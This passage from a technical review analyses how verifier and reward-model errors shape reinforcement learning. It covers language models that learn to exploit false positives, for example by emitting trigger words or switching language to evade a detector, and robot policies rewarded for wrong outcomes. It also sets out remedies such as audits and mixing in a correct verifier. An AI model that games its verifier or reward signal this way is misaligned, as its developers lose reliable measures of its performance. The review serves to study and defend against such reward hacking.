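In a further test, the verifier rewarded only some of the wrong answers containing "python". When it rewarded 80 per cent of them, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. When the verifier rewarded 50 per cent, neither model exploited the error, and training was close to ideal.

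Gupta and Joshi attribute the harmless result at 50 per cent to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends on the true rewards, so changing how often the trigger is rewarded does not change it. A better explanation is Shang and colleagues' account of harmless errors, which is that they receive less than the average reward. A wrong answer that receives 0.5 on average is above the average reward when the model is right 20 per cent of the time, but below it once the model is right more than half the time.

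On this account, the outcome depends on whether the model becomes competent before the trigger takes over. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this competition directly. In one of its tasks, a model judges whether a program has a bug. The reward is b for "correct", which nobody checks, and r for "buggy" if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. For a buggy program, the answer "correct" is a false positive that always receives b. If the model finds a failing input with probability p, trying to find one gives an average reward of pr. The paper's simplest prediction is therefore that the unchecked answer takes over when pr/b is below 1.

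The experiments tested this in seven conditions, using logic problems, programs, and mathematics questions where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run that started above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs that started slightly below 1 recovered because training raised p in time. On one set of logic problems, all four runs that started at 0.95 recovered as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86.

A control experiment that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate, supports this explanation. All nine random-reward runs that started below 1 collapsed, whereas five of nine matching runs with real checking recovered or stayed up. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds rest on one run on each side. Raising r also has a limit. At pr/b = 3, both programming models classified about half of the correct programs as buggy.

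### The shape of the accepted region

Egashira and colleagues also tested a version of the near-miss verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. For a true answer of 100, a two-sided tolerance of 10 per cent accepts anything from 90 to 110, while a one-sided version might accept only 100 to 110. The one-sided version has a lower initial FPR because it accepts fewer wrong answers. Yet it led to worse results, especially for OLMo, where training could collapse instead of reaching a plateau.

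They suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards systematic over- or underestimation. In the example, this happens because a model that is unsure of its arithmetic is most likely to have its answer accepted if it aims for the middle of the accepted range. The middle is 100, the correct answer, with the symmetric tolerance, but 105 with the one-sided tolerance.

The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, collapsed even with a symmetric tolerance, unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01 per cent. This is probably because the model could already produce near misses, so rewarding them did little to encourage improvement.

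Other accepted regions are hard for a model to reach reliably. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range, the FPR usually stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training. They did more harm when the range was wide or lay near 300 tokens, the typical answer length after training with the correct verifier.

### Why false negatives usually do less harm

If a verifier makes only false negatives, the observed reward is never higher than the true reward, so a policy that always earns the full observed reward must always be right. If it makes only false positives, a policy can earn the full observed reward while always being wrong. With only false negatives, a correct policy can still earn the highest observed reward, provided that every problem has some correct answer that the verifier accepts. The model must also produce such answers occasionally, or training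 has nothing to reinforce.

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic verifier errors with a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so the initial false negative rate was close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

False negatives do lasting harm when the model can't learn to avoid them. The clearest case is the verifier described earlier, which rejects every answer to some type of question. A milder case may be a verifier that requires a format that is difficult for the model. OLMo reached 84.6 per cent when it had to use the formula code and 93.0 per cent when it had to avoid it.

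False negatives can also change which false positives a model finds. In one test, the verifier rejected all English answers and accepted non-English answers containing "Certainly". Qwen's training was only delayed, because answering in Chinese kept it from using the word. OLMo, which had evaded the language rule in a different way, collapsed completely.

### Adding correct verdicts

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that developers cannot identify systematic verifier errors from the training data without further information. Its proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Under this assumption, the accepted answers can be labelled right or wrong in different ways that fit the same prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients equally well, so more data of the same kind does not help.

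Egashira and colleagues therefore tested occasional access to a correct verifier. When they used it in one training step out of ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. This only slowed the "python" collapse, and preventing it required the correct verifier in every second step.

In most cases, even when the remedy worked, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the FPR still rose to 1. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, which made all the weights zero, so the model learned only from the steps with the correct verifier. If the correct verifier is used at one step in ten, as few as 50 of 500 steps are useful. In the collapsing case, the faulty steps reinforced the wrong behaviour, which is probably why the model needed so many more correct ones.

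*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes a way to use a reliable verifier more selectively, by running it only on answers that the cheaper verifier has accepted. In one version, it checks each accepted answer with probability q. If an accepted answer normally earns a and should have earned c, a wrong one that the check catches receives

a + (c − a)/q

With a = 1, c = 0 and q = 0.1, this is −9. The wrong answer then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0 on average, as it should. This correction removes the bias but makes individual rewards more variable, as the surrogate reward for random flips does. If the second verifier is reliable, the correction also works for errors that depend on the answer, which the surrogate does not handle. It does not correct false negatives.

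### Errors that nobody planted

The arithmetic experiments isolate one error at a time, while real verifiers can have many errors that interact. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined verifiers that developers already use for mathematics. They compared the verifiers' verdicts with GPT-4o's labels, which agreed closely with human judgements. Nearly all the answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but these verifiers rejected between 7 and 14 per cent of correct answers, depending on the software. The verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model wrote them.

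Huang and colleagues had a small language model re-examine every rejection to recover these answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different verifiers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is 1 − FNR. The last column gives the best average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
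| Rules only | 0.995 | 0.935 | 55.0 |
| Rules, then an unmodified language model | 0.986 | 0.968 | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 0.983 | 0.973 | 55.6 |

The two combined verifiers have almost the same precision and recall, but training with them went differently. With the unmodified model, the observed reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. With the fine-tuned model, the observed reward surged after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply, and training eventually collapsed. Policies can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes, and the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does little to predict this. Training with a different fine-tuned verifier, which outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning, showed no such divergence.

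The comparison also suggests that natural false negatives can cause more than a delay. The unmodified model's 2.3-point advantage over rules alone did not shrink with further training. In the arithmetic task, a model could avoid rejection by changing one habit, but here the accepted form can depend on how someone wrote the reference answer, which the model never sees. For example, 45° was rejected where the reference was π/4. Some natural errors are easier to avoid. Xin describes an audit in which most false negatives came from a few features, such as spacing and final punctuation.

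Natural false positives don't always lead to exploitation either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small programming model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a standard set of Python problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the others used about a hundred newer tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, however, models trained with the newer tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.75 points.

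The tests passed the same wrong program every time, but the share of these false positives did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the most common category, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training probably had no shared habit to reinforce. Zhang also confirmed real bugs in only about half of the programs that counted as false positives, so the tests were less faulty than they first appeared. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or longer training might give a different result.

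### A synthesis of 58 studies

In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of verifier error matters more than the error rate. They say random errors usually only delay learning, while a false positive that the policy learns to produce can lead to a plateau or a collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, as in Zhang's experiment. They add that the model's existing behavior determines whether it finds an exploitable error. Training length, drift penalties and the supply of genuine successes determine whether a delay becomes a permanent loss.

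The survey brings together evidence from many verifiers, but it takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so it is not a fully independent test of the arithmetic results. The error rate also matters. In one study the survey covers, judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it.

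The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers used for agents that carry out long tasks, but no study that trained such agents to examine the effects of verifier errors.

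## Errors of vision-language reward models and their effect on instructed agents

A success classifier for a robot or a game character judges images, so its natural mistakes differ from those of a language model's verifier, which keywords and number formats can mislead. In 2024, Huang and colleagues, who introduced the red and blue pills, studied these mistakes in models that score the similarity between a trajectory and an instruction. Their instructed agents often did worse than agents with no instructions. By 2026, robotics researchers were training classifiers on tens of thousands of robot videos and testing what policies learn from the remaining errors.

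### What a similarity score misses

Huang and colleagues describe two weaknesses. First, the score can reflect the words and the general appearance of a scene but not what changed in it, which is how the blue pill is mistaken for the red one. Second, the score may not depend on whether the agent carried out every part of an instruction, or in what order. For example, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may be rewarded for just picking up the tool, and one told to switch off a machine before servicing it may be rewarded for servicing it first and then switching it off.

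To test for both weaknesses, they fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used model that embeds images and text, on expert play from three games. They then took trajectories that matched their instructions and tried to break the match by playing the frames backwards or negating the instruction ("do not..."). They also joined two trajectories and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side or removed one half. The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the fine-tuning data had included similar pairs as examples of mismatches. Removing the second instruction is a questionable test, though, because the trajectory still fulfils the first.

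### Results in Montezuma, Minigrid and Crafter

The three games rarely give rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the character crosses rooms full of ladders, ropes and enemies to fetch keys. In Minigrid, the agent must touch objects in a given order in a grid of rooms. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game. Each instructed agent followed a written walkthrough, one instruction at a time, and received similarity rewards on top of the game's own. The reward model Pixl2R scored only the latest image, while ELLM- scored a stretch of recent behaviour. For comparison, an agent without instructions received an exploration reward, DEIR, for reaching unfamiliar situations.

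The scores below combine the agent's success rates on all the subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with similarity rewards did worse than agents given no added reward in every game, although the difference in Montezuma was small. Maps of where the agents received reward showed false positives over large areas. In Montezuma, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs. Minigrid also had many false negatives, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its abstract shapes being unlike the images CLIP was trained on.

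Reward errors don't explain the whole gap. The Crafter walkthrough described how to work towards mining a diamond but not what to do when a zombie attacks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it hindered the agent. Even with an error-free instruction reward, the agent learned a shorter Montezuma task more slowly than with an exploration reward. The instructed agent followed the walkthrough down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while the exploring agent discovered that it could jump straight to a rope.

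Huang and colleagues add that a classifier can look accurate on saved data and still train a poor agent. They report a precision of 0.98 in Crafter, meaning only 2 per cent of the accepted pairs were wrong. That figure is doubtful because, for Pixl2R, the same table lists a recall of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.90. If precision and recall were both 0.98, accuracy would be at least 0.96. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would fit a precision of about 0.62.

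### Planting errors in a perfect reward

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues computed an error-free reward from the game's internal state and made two flawed versions of it. One removed the reward from a chosen percentage of the rewarded places. The other kept all the rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at a chosen percentage of locations on the map. The added rewards lowered the agents' scores more than the missing ones did.

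However, the percentages are not comparable. On a hypothetical map with 10 rewarded places and 1,000 others, 20 per cent means 2 missing rewards in the first version and 200 extra ones, worth 20 in total, in the second. The test also differs from a classifier that rewards a failure as much as a success every time, because each planted reward was small and the agent could collect it only once. True rewards were so rare that a little false reward could easily outweigh them, and Huang and colleagues accept that their setting may exaggerate the harm. Finally, the game's own reward still marked the goal when the instruction reward was missing, so false negatives would do more harm if the classifier were the only source of reward.

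A second, more informative experiment used the shorter Montezuma task. An agent with only an exploration reward always learned to reach the exit, as did an agent that also had the error-free instruction reward. When the agent also received small rewards for coming near each target, the success rate fell to 73.3 per cent. When it could collect rewards for later instructions before completing earlier ones, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent. That agent kept walking to the exit door without the key. Completing every instruction would still have earned the largest total reward, but training stalled before the agent discovered this, much as it did with some of the planted triggers in language models.

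### The argument from pessimism

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why false positives should be worse. They treat the classifier's reward as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the best return V\*(s) available from state s. The agent receives part of the heuristic value of each new state as extra reward and discounts later rewards more heavily. The heuristic is called pessimistic if, in every state,

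h(s) ≤ max over actions of [r(s, a) + γ × average h(s′)]

Some next step must justify the current estimate. If a dead end has a true value of 0.3 but h is 0.8, and h is not too high in the states that follow, no step can justify the 0.8.

An existing theorem gives a two-term upper bound on the return lost through errors in the heuristic h. The first term sums V\* − h over the states the best policy visits, so underestimates enlarge it. The second sums h minus the best value in the modified problem over the states the agent visits. This second term is never positive when h is pessimistic, but an overestimate can make it positive, and it may keep growing as the agent returns to overestimated states.

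This argument is weaker than it looks, because a larger upper bound does not mean a larger loss, and underestimates also enlarge the bound through its first term. More importantly, a single false negative can break pessimism. Suppose the goal is two moves away and γ = 0.9, so the correct values are 0.9 now and 1 after the first move. If the classifier misses the first move, h is 0.9 now and 0 afterwards. The best next step then gives a value of only 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is below the current h of 0.9. Lowering all the values in proportion would preserve pessimism, but scattered false negatives may not.

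### BiMI

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), is the one-time reward with a calibrated threshold described earlier, minus a discount for signals that fire too often:

reward = max(accepted − f, 0)

Here "accepted" is 1 if the similarity exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of recent time steps at which the classifier accepted that instruction. If that share is 30 per cent, the reward for an acceptance is only 0.7. A threshold that accepts 90 per cent of known matches keeps the false negative rate near 10 per cent on similar data, but it does not limit the false positive rate, because it is calculated without any failures. If blue-pill episodes score as high as red-pill ones, the classifier accepts about 90 per cent of the blue-pill episodes. An acceptance also moves the agent on to the next instruction, so a false positive makes it skip an instruction it has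 not completed.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- and exploration | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and exploration | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

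BiMI tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid and raised it slightly in Montezuma. It lowered the score in Crafter, because its discount for frequent signals penalises the repeated eating and drinking the agent needs to survive. Without this discount, the threshold and one-time reward raised Pixl2R's Crafter score from 9.4 to 10.7.

Instructions clearly improved scores over exploration alone only in Montezuma, and only when combined with both BiMI and the exploration reward. This combination scored about the same as exploration alone in Minigrid and much lower in Crafter.

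### Other early results

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, found a similar problem in simulated robot arms. In a door-opening task, the robot moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. They left CLIP unchanged and trained two small networks on top of its embeddings, so that images from successful attempts score higher than images from failed ones. Until the first successes appear, a second agent trained only on the true reward takes turns controlling the robot to help it get unstuck. The method improved learning, but it needs the true reward, which a success classifier is supposed to replace.

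Baumli and colleagues had reported better results in 2023. Their agents had to find, lift and place objects in a simulated home, or open apps on a simulated Android phone. The agents learned only from the thresholded outputs of CLIP, which was not fine-tuned. The true reward stayed below the observed reward but rose with it, and within the training budget it never fell while the observed reward kept rising. Enlarging the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made its outputs more accurate and produced better agents.

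Several differences may explain why these results contrast with those of Huang and colleagues. Baumli and colleagues' softmax over alternative instructions makes it harder to mistake one listed object for another. Their tasks were short, and a single image could usually show the outcome. Each episode also ended at the first acceptance, so the agent could not accumulate false rewards. With longer training, the agent might still have found an exploitable error.

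### Error rates of recent robot detectors

More recent detectors judge whole videos, and their error rate depends on what they have to see in the video. The FailBench tests by Navasardyan and colleagues cover 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Detectors did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts make contact, none had a balanced accuracy above 0.60, which corresponds to a J of 0.20. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, and more reasoning did not help. Five detectors fine-tuned on robot failures did worse than their base models.

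Guo and colleagues tested their classifier on 40 attempts. When prompted for a yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes, giving an FPR of 0.44, an FNR of 0.32 and a J of 0.24. Their 0.8 threshold greatly reduced false positives. Over two rounds of training, the policy's average success rate on five tasks rose from 46.0 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent when it imitated only real successes.

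Two features of this system probably limited the damage from the classifier's errors. People labelled the real attempts, so the classifier only selected among imagined ones generated by a learned video simulator. The policy also imitated the selected attempts for just two rounds, which gave it little opportunity to learn to exploit those errors. The simulator can also cause false positives by showing a success where the real attempt would fail. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations alone, it did this in 11 of 20 failed interactions. Adding the policy's own attempts, including failures, to the simulator's training data reduced this to 1 in 20.

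Even much newer general-purpose models can ignore relevant evidence. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a robot that was supposed to put a cube on another cube or in a tray. A cube still in the gripper counted as a failure. In judging whether the robot had succeeded, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 gave almost no weight to their own reports that the gripper was holding the cube, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash took such reports into account.

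### Training on failures

Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so a classifier has few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by pairing videos of successful attempts with instructions that those attempts did not fulfil, and by cutting the videos short. Their classifiers score attempts from 1 to 5. The smaller one, with 4 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.85 points when trained with these extra examples and 1.45 without them.

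They then trained a real robot with three sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Human | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

The classifier with the smaller average error produced the better policy in both tasks. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a classifier's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. But they counted only successes, so their results don't show what the policies did when they failed.

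### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers and counted how often it opened the upper drawer instead. The rewards came from one of two published robot reward models, RoboReward-8B or Robometer. The team trained the policies in simulation and tested some of them on a real robot without further training.

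| Training reward | Success, simulation (%) | Wrong drawer, simulation (%) | Success, real robot (%) | Wrong drawer, real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | not run | not run |
| True outcome | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

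Both learned rewards made the policy succeed more often, but also open the wrong drawer more often. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Training reinforces outcomes that score above average, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both replaced failures in which the robot achieved little, even though opening the wrong drawer scored slightly lower than success.

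Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time. The overall figure is high because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17 per cent of all failures, and successes outscored the others about 91 per cent of the time (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85). In related tests, the success threshold in Robometer's published training method accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of successes.

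Luo and colleagues turned this explanation into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer collects attempts from the untrained policy, labels the wrong-object failures, and compares their average reward with that of the attempts they could replace. In a cube-stacking task, the check correctly predicted which of three arrangements would make these failures more common. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent, while in the other two it fell from 18 per cent to zero. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, the developer needs to know which wrong outcome to look for.

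The repair works only for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its starting position and re-renders the images, which Robometer then scores. Opening the wrong drawer therefore looks the same as doing nothing. Training on this reward worked about as well as training on the true outcome. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved did not work in the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

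### Failures that become harder to detect

A classifier's error rate can change during training even if the policy never learns from its outputs. Guan and colleagues trained a simulated robot to place a cube in a tray, using only attempts that had truly succeeded. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, also classified the attempts, but its outputs were not used in training. Training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent. Among failures in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor, the share that the model misclassified as successes rose from 31.1 to 50.0 per cent.

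The remaining failures more often had the cube below the tray's rim, which hides the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 such failures and none of 160 with the cube above the rim. Undetected failures of this type still fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts, because failures overall became so rare. The policy's design may have contributed, since releasing and holding the cube used the same height settings.

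Guan and colleagues also compared systematic errors with random ones, this time using the judge to choose which attempts the policy would imitate. In a control version, the program shuffled the judge's acceptances among the successes and, separately, among the failures. This kept the number of each kind of error in that round the same, but the errors were no longer tied to particular states. In the most extreme setting, the policy succeeded in 75.8 per cent of attempts with the judge's own errors and 92.8 per cent with the shuffled ones. The judge's own errors led to 15.4 per cent of the final attempts leaving the cube on the table behind the tray, compared with 1.2 per cent after shuffling. The targeted failures were clearly more common with the judge's own errors in four of the eight settings, and the other four showed little or no reliable difference. Each setting had only five pairs of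 runs.

### Stricter thresholds and second views

A stricter threshold helped in most settings but did serious harm in one. The table shows final success rates when the judge alone selected the attempts, when it used a stricter threshold, and when it had to confirm each acceptance from a second camera angle. Selecting attempts by their true outcome gave a final success rate of 97.0 per cent.

| Judge, task and camera | Judge alone (%) | Stricter threshold (%) | Second view (%) |
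|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stacking, oblique | 85.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stacking, low front | 91.4 | 72.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, oblique | 96.4 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, low front | 75.6 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stacking, oblique | 87.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stacking, low front | 95.2 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, oblique | 84.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
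| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, low front | 95.6 | 94.6 | 97.4 |

In the setting where success fell to 72.8 per cent, the threshold was so strict that it accepted only about a third of genuine successes in an earlier test. The second view gave more consistent results because it could reveal a gap or a misplaced cube hidden from the first camera. It also required another image and query for each accepted attempt, so part of its advantage came from more information.

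## Which robustness assumptions fail for learned success classifiers

Wang and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the best policy from noisy rewards, yet Luo and colleagues trained a robot whose noisy rewards made it open the wrong drawer more often. These findings are compatible because the proof has conditions that the drawer detectors did not meet. Written out in full, the case for robustness has six premises:

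1. The detector's error rates depend only on the true reward.
2. The detector draws its errors afresh at each query.
3. The error rates stay the same while the policy changes.
4. The designer knows the confusion matrix or can estimate it.
5. The detector beats chance, so Youden's index J is positive.
6. The true reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

If all six premises hold, the surrogate reward is correct on average in every state, and Q-learning with it converges to the best policy. Some results need fewer premises. For instance, a designer who knows the matrix can correct a detector with a negative J, and random flips preserve the ranking of policies in single-verdict tasks even without correction.

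### Error rates that differ between failures

Suppose the classifier in the pill room accepts the red pill (G) 90 per cent of the time, always accepts the blue pill (N), and never accepts any other failure (E). Early in training, one failure in ten ends at N. The measured false positive rate (FPR) is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and the false negative rate (FNR) is also 0.1. A detector that flips each verdict with probability 0.1 has the same confusion matrix. The table compares the two detectors' average rewards before and after the correction.

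| Outcome | True reward | Random flips, observed | This classifier, observed | Random flips, surrogate | This classifier, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The surrogate reward is 1.125 for an acceptance and −0.125 for a rejection. Its average over all failures is correct, since 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0, but it is too high at N and too low at E. The observed reward was already higher at N than at G, and the correction keeps that order because it only shifts the reward and multiplies it by a positive number.

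*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls this premise standard in the literature on mislabelled data and adds that it works in practice even where the noise may vary between inputs. That experience comes from supervised learning, though, where the inputs are fixed. If a tenth of the failures in a dataset are blue pills, that share stays the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour affects which inputs the classifier receives, so the share can rise until every episode involves a blue pill.

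A better defence is that the premise is stronger than necessary. With one undiscounted verdict per episode, G has the highest observed reward as long as the classifier accepts each failure less often than it accepts G. If it accepted 60 per cent of blue pills instead of all of them, the errors would still depend on the type of failure, but taking the red pill would still be the best policy.

### Repeated verdicts that always agree

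Wang and colleagues' estimator takes the most common classifier output for each state and action as the true reward and counts the other outputs as errors. If a deterministic classifier receives the same image every time, its output never varies, so the estimator counts no errors. After a thousand visits to the blue pill, all accepted, it records a true reward of 1 and an error rate of zero. The confusion matrix starts with zero error rates and these visits never change it, so the surrogate reward stays equal to the observed reward.

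In practice, two visits to the same state rarely produce identical images, because lighting, camera noise and the exact position of the gripper vary. A language model that samples its judgement can also give different answers for the same video. This variation restores some of the randomness that the estimator needs, but it helps only where the classifier is right more often than wrong.

Suppose the images vary, and the agent visits G, N and E equally often. The classifier accepts 90 per cent of images at G and none at E. If it accepts 70 per cent at N, the majority vote still estimates N's true reward as 1 and counts the 30 per cent of correct rejections as false negatives. The surrogate reward is then 1.25 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, which raises the average reward at N from 0.7 to 0.875. If the classifier accepts only 40 per cent at N, the vote correctly estimates N's true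 reward as 0, and the correction lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.29.

A learned success classifier can make the same confident mistake on different images. Guan and colleagues tested one that accepted nearly all the failures in which the tray's rim hid the gap under the cube, so a majority vote over images of those failures would have been wrong.

### Error rates that move with the policy

Even a careful measurement with true labels applies only to the policy that produced the recordings. Measuring again later does not solve the problem if the designer still pools all failures into one rate. The table shows how the average surrogate rewards in the pill room change as N becomes more common among the failures, even when the designer re-estimates the matrix perfectly.

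| Share of failures at N | J | G | N | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | −8 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 | −1 | 19 |

G always earns the correct average of 1, and the failures together always average 0, but one kind of failure always earns more than G. Up to a share of 0.9, that failure is N, and each new estimate makes N more attractive. Beyond 0.9, J is negative, so the correction starts to reward rejections and E earns by far the most. An agent trained this way could alternate between the two failures and never settle on the red pill.

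Gupta and Joshi cite a large drift in a real verifier's error rate, reported in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which had 15 language models check one another's answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions, its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers that it rejects, was 0.68 for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its FPR therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Since J equals the true negative rate minus the FNR, J could be at most 0.17 for the stronger model.

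Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistakes each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which a verifier can spot, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. When another language model checked the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer in those written by stronger models.

This comparison is only indirect evidence of drift during training, because it involves different models rather than one model as it learns. The verifiers also had no reference answers, and Gupta and Joshi say drift is still a hypothesis for verifiers that have them. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and may share blind spots. Shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation, since almost all the verifiers rejected fewer of the stronger models' mistakes, in all three subject areas.

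Error rates change during some training runs, as they did with the near-miss verifier of Egashira and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge checked medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

The best evidence for stable error rates comes from Zhang's experiment with leaky unit tests. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive weight went to wrong programs. Yet the share of rewarded false positives stayed flat in two of the three model families and fell slightly in the third. Tasks with leakier tests before training tended to produce more false positives both early and late in training, with rank correlations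 of 0.77 and 0.76. Drift in error rates therefore seems to require a mistake that the policy can learn to repeat.

### Retraining the classifier during training

If the policy finds new mistakes, the classifier can learn from them. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method in which the designer supplies examples of goal states and the agent learns the reward from them. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that VICE can be implemented by adversarially training a classifier to distinguish these examples from the current policy's behaviour.

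In the simplest version of adversarial training, the classifier sees equal numbers of examples and policy samples. Its ideal score for a state s is then

share of examples at s / (share of examples at s + share of policy samples at s)

Suppose all the examples show G, while the policy ends at N in 90 per cent of episodes and at G in the other 10 per cent. N then scores 0 / (0 + 0.9) = 0, and G scores 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91. Each visit to the blue pill supplies another counterexample, so exploiting the mistake helps to correct it, provided that the classifier can tell the two pills apart.

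The method also treats the policy's real successes as counterexamples. Once the agent always reaches G, half the images of G are mislabeled and the classifier's score for G falls to 0.5. VICE uses a more complex formula that includes the policy's action probabilities, but its reward still changes throughout training, so a confusion matrix measured in one round may be out of date in the next.

VICE also required success examples to include actions as well as states, and actions are unnatural for a person to supply. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* removed this requirement and added active queries, in which a person labels some of the states the agent reaches. These labels are most useful for states that the classifier scores highly, since any exploitable false positives will be among them. Unlike another vote by the same classifier, a person's label can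 show that a high score is wrong.

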